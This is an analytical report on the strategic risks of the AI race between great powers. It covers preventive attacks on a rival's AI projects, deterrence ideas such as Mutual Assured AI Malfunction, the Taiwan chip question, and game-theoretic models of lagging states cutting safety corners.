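The doubtful laggard gives each step about even odds, yet its motive to attack is less than a sixth as strong as the convinced laggard's. Suppose nuclear war is the only consequence of attacking that either fears, and both consider it twice as bad as domination. The convinced laggard would then accept up to a 15 per cent chance of nuclear war in order to attack, and the doubtful one only about 2 per cent.

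### When an attack is likeliest

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses three scenarios to examine when a state might be tempted to start a preventive war over AGI. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, whose framework has four variables. Clark (2025) quotes and discusses them in *Import AI 430*.

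| Variable | An attack is likelier if the attacker expects | An attack is less likely if the attacker expects |
|---|---|---|
| The coming shift in power | A large, fast and lasting shift | AI to spread slowly through the economy and armed forces, leaving time to catch up |
| How well an attack would work | To disable a few vital sites | The rival to carry on from scattered, well-protected data centres |
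| What an attack would cost | To keep the conflict limited | A general war |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | War or extreme demands once the rival is stronger | To be able to live with a stronger rival |

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country to build AGI to keep its advantage. These are expectations about the future, so the framework supports the view that the direction and speed of change matter more than the present gap.

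They still judge war unlikely. They also conclude that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack to preserve it than a state that is behind is to attack to prevent it. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would have better weapons and expect less damage from retaliation, while a state that is behind would be provoking an opponent it expected to become much stronger soon. The nuclear cases fit this pattern, since the states that considered attacking were ahead of their targets. However, these are judgements about scenarios, and no country has yet had a monopoly on AGI.

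### Decisive advantage and nuclear retaliation

The first premise is hard to satisfy because, as Patell and Guest note, a state leading in AI would have to reduce the harm it expected from a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation to a level it could accept.

People who think this possible usually expect AI to speed up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that unrestrained development would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. Rendall and colleagues also report fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence.

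Fearon disagrees in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. If the leader built a better defence, the rival could add missiles and decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia's development of a nuclear-powered torpedo appears to be partly a response to American missile defences.

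A first strike would have to be extremely reliable to destroy every warhead in a large arsenal. Suppose a state has 300 usable warheads and its attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average three survive. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each warhead, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one survives.

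Assuming that weapons would fail independently of each other favours Fearon's argument, because an AI that found one flaw in a command system might disable many weapons at once. He replies that states can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks. He adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves or overthrow the government.

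Fearon makes the stronger argument about what AI could do, unless AI finds a common flaw that nobody repairs in time. But a state that is behind could still attack if it wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

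#### A laggard can still do harm

The damage a nuclear-armed state can do depends little on the quality of its AI. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea stop its nuclear programme. Fearon expects the same limits to apply to a country that AGI has made very rich, because wealth would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state.

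He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the bigger and stronger side has the advantage. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

Nuclear weapons therefore weaken a laggard's motive to attack, but it can still do as much damage with them as it could before it fell behind. If its leaders panic, they might try to protect these weapons in dangerous ways. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A laggard might therefore handle its own weapons recklessly even if it never attacks a data centre.

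### Whether Beijing would believe it in time

A government that doubts superintelligence is coming will not risk a war to prevent it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The institute also expects China to follow American progress closely, because American projects are unlikely to be secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. If so, Beijing should usually judge the danger fairly accurately, but it might still interpret good intelligence sceptically.

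Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, gives two other reasons why China might not attack. China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use AGI developed by a private laboratory.

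Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They add that even a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to do anything drastic.

These are good reasons to expect calm while China remains sceptical or expects to catch up, but a sudden breakthrough could quickly change Chinese leaders' minds. If they became convinced only when the United States was close to success, they might be too late to attack, and would have to decide in a hurry if there were still time.

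This complicates Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain, because a belief that American AI will soon be decisive might bring Beijing to negotiate but is also its main reason to attack. Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He recognises that the American government has little control over this, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to attract investment.

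### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

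"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state's superintelligence project threatens its rivals because the state can dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals will therefore try to disable the project, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage. If those fail, they might turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and in the worst case to wider hostilities. A state that expects this has less reason to start such a project.

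Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this standoff already exists by default, and they want to make it safer. They propose that governments clarify what each step of escalation means, place large data centres far from cities, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also propose inspections, so that states do not have to rely on spying. They advise against fortifying data centres to escape sabotage, by analogy with the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences.

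The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which everyone will recognise, but a lagging state has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, so it must decide when the project has become too dangerous. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. He also argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat is therefore not credible, and Mazarr doubts that it would stop either side from developing AI.

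The number of targets matters less if superintelligence depends on only a few sites. The national project that Aschenbrenner favours could be easier to sabotage than a scattered private industry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the same of proposals to build a single large compound in the American desert, which satellites could easily see.

#### How much time sabotage would buy

A single act of sabotage is less useful for winning the race when the laggard is far behind. A six-month setback to the leader would put a state that was three months behind three months ahead, but a state that was two years behind would still be 18 months behind. To overtake the leader, it would have to repeat the attack against a state that was now on guard. But it might still want the extra time to negotiate or to protect its nuclear forces.

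Burdette and Demelash propose making AI infrastructure harder to disable to reduce the incentive to attack it. For example, the leader could build several well-protected data centres so that its progress did not depend on one or two. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster rather than winning the race.

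Protecting AI projects from attack conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. Mueller thinks most measures that protect AI infrastructure don't threaten anyone, because they add little offensive power. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that even rumours of fortification could make rivals suspect a bid for dominance.

Protecting data centres reduces the benefit of attacking them, as the table's second row shows. But if a laggard expects the leader's data centres to be much harder to damage in two years, it has a new reason to attack now. The leader could avoid most of this problem by spreading out its data centres gradually, before its rivals believe that superintelligence is close.

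Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and then adds risks such as misuse and misaligned AI. These risks could give the two sides reason to cooperate on limiting the technology's spread.

### Retaliation

Mueller points out that an attacker can hide a small act of sabotage more easily than a large one, but that a small act may achieve less. Very few states could bombard American AI facilities from the air, and none could do so anonymously, so the attacker would have to fear America's conventional and nuclear forces. A minor computer intrusion would almost certainly not provoke a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure how serious an attack would have to be to provoke one.

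A state that is behind is therefore more likely to choose covert sabotage than a missile strike. The risks of sabotage are hard to judge, because the victim might identify the attacker months later or blame the wrong country. Rendall and colleagues add that, because intrusions are secret, a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its own systems were already compromised. Both sides might then expect to win the confrontation.

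Retaliation in kind may not deter a laggard, because if the two countries destroyed each other's best AI projects, the laggard would lose the weaker one. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. This is one way a wider gap could directly increase the danger, since the laggard would have less AI to lose. China would still have reason to avoid such an exchange if its factories and public services depended on the same data centres as its best AI project.

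A failed attack would also give the leader a strong reason to use its future advantage against the laggard, and the leader might not retaliate until it was much more powerful. This prospect deters only a government that still hopes for decent terms from the leader.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it were able to. They argue that this reassurance would serve America's own interest, because a preventive war would do great harm even to the winner.

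The promise is hard to make credible for two reasons. A penalty that matters to the United States today might seem trivial once the country dominates the world. Its intentions could also change, either because new leaders take office or because overwhelming power changes what current leaders want.

Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal, meaning actions that are more convincing than words because they cost something.

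| Signal | What the United States would do | Why a rival might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Make a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken | Domination may be worth more than a good reputation |
| Sunk costs | Pay a price immediately | An aggressive state would pay it too, then wait |
| Instalment costs | Take on a continuing expense, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would keep paying until it was strong enough to attack |
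| Reducible costs | Hand over assets that it gets back only by keeping its promise | The assets may be worth less than domination |

A state cannot prove that it is peaceful by incurring sunk costs, because an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war. Both avoid the damage, but the aggressive state also keeps its chance to dominate later. It would therefore accept at least as large a sunk cost to appear peaceful, so a rival cannot tell from the cost which kind of state it is facing.

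Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because they give the leader a material reason to keep its word. For the signal to work, the assets at stake would have to be worth more than whatever the leader could gain by breaking its promise. Someone would also have to hold those assets securely, which could be difficult if the leader had become strong enough to seize them.

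The United States might make a stronger promise by building AI that lacked the abilities needed to dominate other countries or refused to use them that way. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to check every advanced system they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a system with no dangerous abilities of its own might make scientific discoveries that someone else could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

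More modestly, American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. This could be useful because rivals may not distinguish between companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. But such a commitment would be a weak signal, since developers could later rewrite the documents.

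None of these measures fully solves the commitment problem. Patell and Guest accept that the measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But if the rival has doubts, a modest change in its beliefs may be enough. In the table's last row, the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader would use its advantage falls from 50 to 20 per cent, which cuts the motive to attack by more than half. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise only has to hold until it does.

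Sharing AI's benefits could also make peace more attractive. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuing and depend on good behaviour, and suggests that American and Chinese companies might develop some AI together. Joint development could reduce Chinese suspicion, but it could also improve China's ability to attack. Mueller also warns that when a state's words and actions conflict, other governments believe the actions. A promise of restraint will therefore persuade Beijing less if Washington is racing to gain a decisive lead.

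### Taiwan and its chip factories

American companies depend on advanced chips made in Taiwan, while China's access to them is already limited. A war that stopped production might therefore hurt AI development in the United States, the leader, more than in China.

Such a war would be a poor way to stop an imminent breakthrough. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, so the United States would mainly lose future growth in its computing power. That loss could matter in a race lasting ten years but would make little difference if superintelligence were six months away. China would also gain little by capturing the factories intact, since they depend on foreign equipment, materials and software.

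A war over Taiwan could be ruinous. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). China usually failed to conquer the island, but all sides suffered heavy losses. The game assumed that China had decided to invade, so it can't show whether falling behind in AI would make that decision more likely.

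AI could still affect the timing of an attack. Fearon guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves to increasingly accurate weapons. If American AI made Taiwan harder to invade every year, Beijing might invade early or not at all. The choice would depend on whether it still thought it could win and how much it cared about the island. In Fearon's auction, China's greater interest in Taiwan could make up for some of its weakness, which might also tempt Chinese leaders to take nuclear risks.

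China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so falling behind in AI is more likely to add to an existing motive for war than to cause a war on its own. Conversely, Mueller notes that if China and the United States went to war over Taiwan for reasons other than AI, either might still attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions.

### Attacks in a game about the AI race

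Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop AI. It typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers found that governments in the game that saw themselves as falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers also said this concern had grown over time.

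*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. International agreements also recurred in the games, although they did not always hold. Losing teams therefore had a peaceful option but sometimes chose force anyway.

The game is useful evidence about people who already accept the first two premises, but much weaker evidence about sceptical governments, because players have to imagine a world in which AI may become enormously powerful. Players also know that nobody will die and that the game will soon end, so war may seem less frightening and more interesting to them than to a real government.

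The findings come from the organisers' observations rather than a controlled experiment, so they cannot separate the effect of being far behind from the effect of falling further behind. To separate the two, the organisers would have to run the same scenario many times with different starting gaps, letting the gap grow in some games and holding it steady in others.

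## Cutting corners from behind: what models of technology races predict

A state behind in AI can take large risks without attacking anyone, by cutting corners in the hope of finishing first. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this choice, and their predictions differ on how the size of the gap affects risk-taking. In some models, a laggard is most reckless when it is close to the leader, while in others it becomes harder to restrain the further behind it falls. Much of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about how bad a failed attempt would be.

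### Deploying early or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to use a powerful technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period both have the same chance of moving up a level. Each state then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. The most powerful version its knowledge allows is also the most dangerous, but a state at level 2 can choose a weaker version it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Below that level, an attempt may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail and leave the race going.

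The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. Enmity, *e*, is how bad a state thinks it would be for its rival to win. It lies between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, so that waiting is worth −*e*. If it deploys now, its attempt has a chance δ of causing a disaster and a chance *r* of ending the race, whether by victory or by disaster. If the attempt does neither, the laggard loses anyway. Deploying is therefore worth −δ − (1 − *r*)*e*, which is better than −*e* when

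*e* × *r* > δ

The laggard deploys early if its enmity multiplied by the chance that its attempt ends the race exceeds the risk of disaster. If its enmity is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, it deploys early when the attempt has a 40 per cent chance of ending the race (0.20 against 0.10), but not when the chance is 15 per cent (0.075 against 0.10).

A state that has drawn level has an even chance of winning if it waits, so its expected loss from waiting is only half of *e*. It also knows enough to use the safer version. If that version's risk of disaster is δ′, then by the same reasoning the state deploys when *e* × *r* > 2δ′. It may deploy more readily than the laggard would, but each deployment is much less dangerous.

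Stafford and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that the product *e* × *r* determines whether a close race is safer than an uneven one. The result holds if the safer version carries little risk, the more dangerous version carries a moderate risk, and technical progress is either slow enough or fast enough. The disaster risks in the table, 11 per cent for the dangerous version and 1 per cent for the safer one, come from one of their illustrations. The table also uses an assumed 14 per cent chance that any attempt at the lower level of power ends the race.

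| Enmity (*e*) | *e* × *r* | State that is behind | State that is level | Which race is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Waits | Waits | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | Waits | Deploys the safer version | The close race |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | Deploys the dangerous version | Deploys the safer version | The uneven race |

In the last row, the race ends in disaster about 40 per cent of the time if one state is behind, and about 7 per cent of the time if the two are level. The laggard's attempt has a 14 per cent chance of ending the race, 11 per cent through disaster and 3 per cent through victory. It goes ahead because it considers defeat nine-tenths as bad as a disaster that would ruin both countries. Few governments may be that hostile, but if the technology were less dangerous, a much less hostile laggard would also go ahead.

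Even a very hostile laggard waits if its technology has little chance of working. As the technology improves, an attempt becomes worth the risk, but a laggard that catches up completely becomes more careful again. A capable, hostile laggard is therefore more dangerous than a state that is level, and a laggard whose technology is unlikely to work is the least dangerous of the three.

In the same model, a small improvement in safety can make disaster more likely. In another of the illustrations, with enmity of 0.3 and a 50 per cent chance that an early attempt ends the race, a laggard following the simple rule will deploy if the risk of disaster is below 15 per cent. In the full model the threshold is about 17 per cent, because a laggard that waits is still exposed to accidents caused by the leader. Suppose researchers cut the risk of the dangerous version from 18 per cent to 16. The laggard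 then deploys instead of waiting, the leader also switches to its most powerful version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 9 per cent to about 17. A larger improvement would have made the race safer. Sharing partial safety advances with a laggard could therefore backfire if fear of an accident has been holding it back.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

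*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing faces a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and would do so safely.

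If the leader pauses, the laggard also prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *P* / (1 − *s*) − 1

Here exp(−*B*) means 2.718 raised to the power −*B*, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- *C* is how bad a loss of control would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means that second place is worth nothing.
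- *s* is the chance that a state that raced and won avoids catastrophe, here 0.85.
- *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both pause. It equals 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap in capability.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the more the result depends on luck and the less on the gap.
- *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ is the boost that a state gets from racing while its rival pauses.

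The table gives the lowest value of *C* at which the laggard would pause.

| Assumptions | Threshold when the states are level | Threshold when the gap is very wide |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| *W* = 0.5, σ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In the first row, a state that is level will pause if it thinks a loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state very far behind, the threshold is 4.2 times.

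Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it an opening.

Subversion is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a large American lead would allow time for safety work, because the leader's pause makes racing attractive to the laggard. A hopeless laggard is also the hardest to restrain here, which seems to contradict Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, where such a laggard waits.

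### Cautious when level, reckless in the middle, resigned far behind

The two models differ in when the laggard risks a disaster. In the first, every attempt to deploy may cause one, so an attempt with almost no chance of success still carries the full danger. In the second, racing is dangerous only if the racing state wins, so a state with almost no chance of winning has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. With σ = 0.1, racing while the rival pauses multiplies a very weak laggard's chance of winning by about 4.5, but multiplies the chance of a state level with its rival by only about 1.6, from 50 to 82 per cent.

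The following calculation, which is in neither paper, adds only a fixed cost of racing to Roussel and colleagues' model. The cost is 0.03, or 3 per cent of the value of a safe win, and might represent money taken from other programmes, foreign sanctions, or accidents during development. In the table, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2, and the leader is assumed to have paused.

| Gap (Δ) | Laggard's chance of winning if it pauses | Its chance if it races | Gain from racing | Gain after the fixed cost | Choice |
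|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | −0.05 | −0.08 | Pauses |
| 0.1 | 27% | 62% | 0.07 | 0.04 | Races |
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 0.09 | 0.06 | Races |
| 0.3 | 5% | 18% | 0.05 | 0.02 | Races |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 3% | 0.01 | −0.02 | Gives up |

When the two states are level, each already has an even chance of a safe win, and racing would put that at risk. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard has little to protect and can triple its chance by racing. At 0.5, racing still helps, but too little to outweigh even a small fixed cost. With that cost, the laggard that would otherwise be hardest to restrain accepts second place, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

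The gap in this table can be translated into the laggard's own estimate of its chance of winning under a mutual pause, but it is not measured in months, so nobody can look up China's position. With these numbers, a state races if it puts that chance between about 2 and 37 per cent. A higher cost narrows that range, and a cost above about 0.09 would stop the laggard from racing at any gap.

The laggard gains most from racing at a gap of about 0.2, but the danger of catastrophe is greatest when the gap is small enough that the leader races too. At a gap of 0.1, a leader that expected the laggard to race would also race, and the chance of catastrophe would be 15 per cent. At 0.2, the leader would keep pausing (Subversion), and the chance would be about 6 per cent because the laggard would probably lose. At 0.3, it would be about 3 per cent.

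Widening the gap can therefore make a laggard more or less reckless, depending on how large the gap already is. If a leader extends a narrow lead to a moderate one, a cautious rival could become reckless, and the leader might have to extend its lead much further before the rival gave up.

### The finish line

All these calculations assume that the race ends once, with a winner. In Stafford and colleagues' model, either state can end the race from any position. They expect that if a race could also end with one side dropping out, corner-cutting would be worst when the laggard was close to giving up, because extra effort would matter most then.

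That expectation suggests that the direction of change matters too, though the formulas leave it out. Suppose a laggard is at a gap of 0.2 and expects to be at 0.5 next year. Against a paused leader, it has a 38 per cent chance of winning if it races now and 3 per cent if it waits a year. This reason for racing now resembles the argument for preventive attack, except that the state takes a risk with its own technology instead of attacking someone else's. A laggard that expects the gap to close has a reason to wait, since it may soon be level and able to win more safely.

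Another part of the assumption is that only the winner's technology can do harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show how much a model's predictions depend on this. In their model, each state divides its effort between safety and performance, and the state that performs better is more likely to win. Decisiveness measures how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance when decisiveness is 5 and more than 99 per cent when it is 50.

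When decisiveness is extremely high and both states know the gap, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's safety level is the leader's multiplied by one minus enmity. With enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader's technology would have a 50 per cent chance of working safely and the laggard's only 5 per cent. At a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader's chance reaches 100 per cent, but the laggard's is still only 10 per cent. A wide gap makes the race safe because the careful leader wins, even though the laggard still takes large risks.

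That distinction matters if the loser can also cause a disaster. A laboratory that finished second, whether Chinese or American, could still lose control of its system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety counts for more, partly because losers tend to be the states that cut the most corners. Each state also has less reason to be careful when its rival's carelessness could ruin the result anyway. In the version of the model where neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, each state's safety level falls by 45 per cent when the loser's safety is made to count as much as the winner's, unless that level was at or near the maximum before.

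### Uncertainty about the gap

States rarely know exactly how far behind they are, and this uncertainty can make them either more or less likely to race. In the table above, a laggard at a gap of 0.5 gives up. But if the leader hides its strength and the laggard thinks the gap is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its average gain from racing is about 0.04, which is more than the cost, so it races. A laggard at a gap of 0.1 would race if it knew the gap, but if it thinks the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, its average gain is only 0.01, so it pauses.

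Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same two effects with a different model. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Openness is usually safer, but secrecy is safer in very decisive races between hostile states, where a tiny lead settles the result. With the numbers in their main illustration, secrecy becomes safer at a decisiveness of about 6. States take the least risk when they do not know even their own capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

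Decisiveness is the inverse of Roussel and colleagues' σ, so their main example, with σ = 0.1, has a decisiveness of 10. They suggest, without proving it, that more uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain. That is plausible for a race as decisive as their example but may be wrong for one in which luck matters more. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), an earlier draft by the same team as the 2023 article, cites research on contests by Kostas Bimpikis and colleagues, who found that competitors who are behind work harder when they do not know how their rivals are doing than when they know they are behind.

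The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American missile programme in the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly thought it was far behind. Khrushchev hoped his boasts about Soviet missiles would persuade Washington to give up, but he offered no public proof of them. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, the United States actually had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

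The mistaken belief can explain only the start of this build-up. The United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after learning that it was ahead. Building more missiles is also different from building unsafe ones, so the case is better evidence of extra effort than of cutting corners.

Their example of a known, narrow gap is the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after Sputnik. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. For a known, wide gap they point to countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to race. Both also had other reasons for restraint, including the penalties for being caught and the civilian technology available to states that accepted inspections.

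These results are a reason not to exaggerate a lead in AI. A leader that claims without proof to be far ahead may frighten its rival without persuading it to give up. Proving the lead would be safer if the gap is wide, but showing that the race is close could make both sides less careful.

### Disaster, defeat and second place

In the models that predict a cautious laggard, the laggard would rather lose than suffer a shared disaster. If it thinks defeat is just as bad, enmity is 1 and Stafford and colleagues' condition becomes *r* > δ, which holds whenever the attempt has any chance of winning. Even a nearly hopeless laggard then deploys, unless trying has some other drawback. Leaders who believe defeat would end their regime could reason this way, although the disaster might kill them as well. Rendall and colleagues think some officials might accept a risk above 10 per cent of losing control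 if falling behind seemed intolerable.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) argues that the size of a potential disaster may not affect a state's decision to deploy. If its rival will deploy anyway, and a failure by either state would ruin both, the state faces the risk of disaster whether it deploys or waits. The disaster then cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the difference between winning and losing. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases where both states deploy although each expects a net loss. A larger disaster expands this region because it makes deployment a worse bet without changing either state's decision.

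The cancellation is exact only if both states' systems are equally dangerous, and a laggard that cuts corners is likely to have the more dangerous one. Suppose second place is worth nothing and the leader's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard's system has a 15 per cent chance, deploying first adds 5 percentage points of risk, and the laggard will deploy unless it considers a disaster more than 17 times as bad as winning is good. If its system has a 30 per cent chance, that threshold falls to 3.5 times. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain a laggard that knows its system is much more dangerous than the leader's, but does little to restrain one that thinks the two are about equally safe.

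Tan's argument applies to a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will advance. Tan contrasts it with a model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, in which states choose beforehand whether to race, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. A lagging state that has watched the leader accelerate for years will probably assume that the leader will keep advancing.

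A worthwhile second place weakens the motive to race in all of these models. In the last row of the threshold table, where second place is worth half as much as winning, a laggard for which a loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good would pause whatever the size of the gap, even if racing cost nothing. Tan similarly finds that sharing enough of the winner's gains would close the suicide region, as would making a state that causes a disaster pay heavily for it. Such a payment would be hard to enforce after a real catastrophe, and hard to enforce between states in any case. A promise to share gains runs into the commitment problem. Even without such a promise, a laggard that expects to copy the leader's system and trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it may have a *W* well below 1, and therefore little reason to cut corners.

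### Should the laggard pause first?

*Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a laggard with no hope of winning should stop openly so that the leader can slow down. The laggard should prefer to lose to a state that has taken the time to make its AI safe. It need not be confident that the leader will use the time well, because even a small chance of a safer result is better than none.

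The argument requires that the laggard cannot catch up at current speeds and does not expect the leader to slow down enough to be overtaken. Second place must also be worth too little to keep competing for, yet the laggard must still prefer living under the leader to a takeover by uncontrolled AI. These last two conditions are hard to meet together, because a laggard that would get nothing from the leader may not prefer the leader's rule to an AI takeover.

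The case for pausing is weaker if the laggard still has a small chance of winning. Suppose second place is worth nothing, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader will respond with a pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The laggard's pause is then worth 0.5 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.10 of the value of winning, so it makes sense if the laggard's chance of winning is below about 10 per cent. If the leader has only a 20 per cent chance of responding, and its pause would cut the risk by 5 points, the limit falls to about 2 per cent. Pausing therefore makes sense only for a laggard that is nearly certain it has lost or expects a large benefit from the leader's pause.

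How much the laggard's cooperation helps depends on how long the leader wants to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer of these ideas left to absorb as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap. The leader could therefore pause for almost a year and stay ahead without its rival's cooperation.

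Gan starts from a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts this to 29 per cent, and a pause by both cuts it to 27 per cent. The follower's restraint adds little over one year, but it makes a longer pause possible, and a 24-month pause by both cuts the chance to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's project remains dangerous until it is also finished, the chance is still 79 per cent after a 24-month pause. A follower that pauses and later resumes with poor safety practices may therefore reduce the risk very little.

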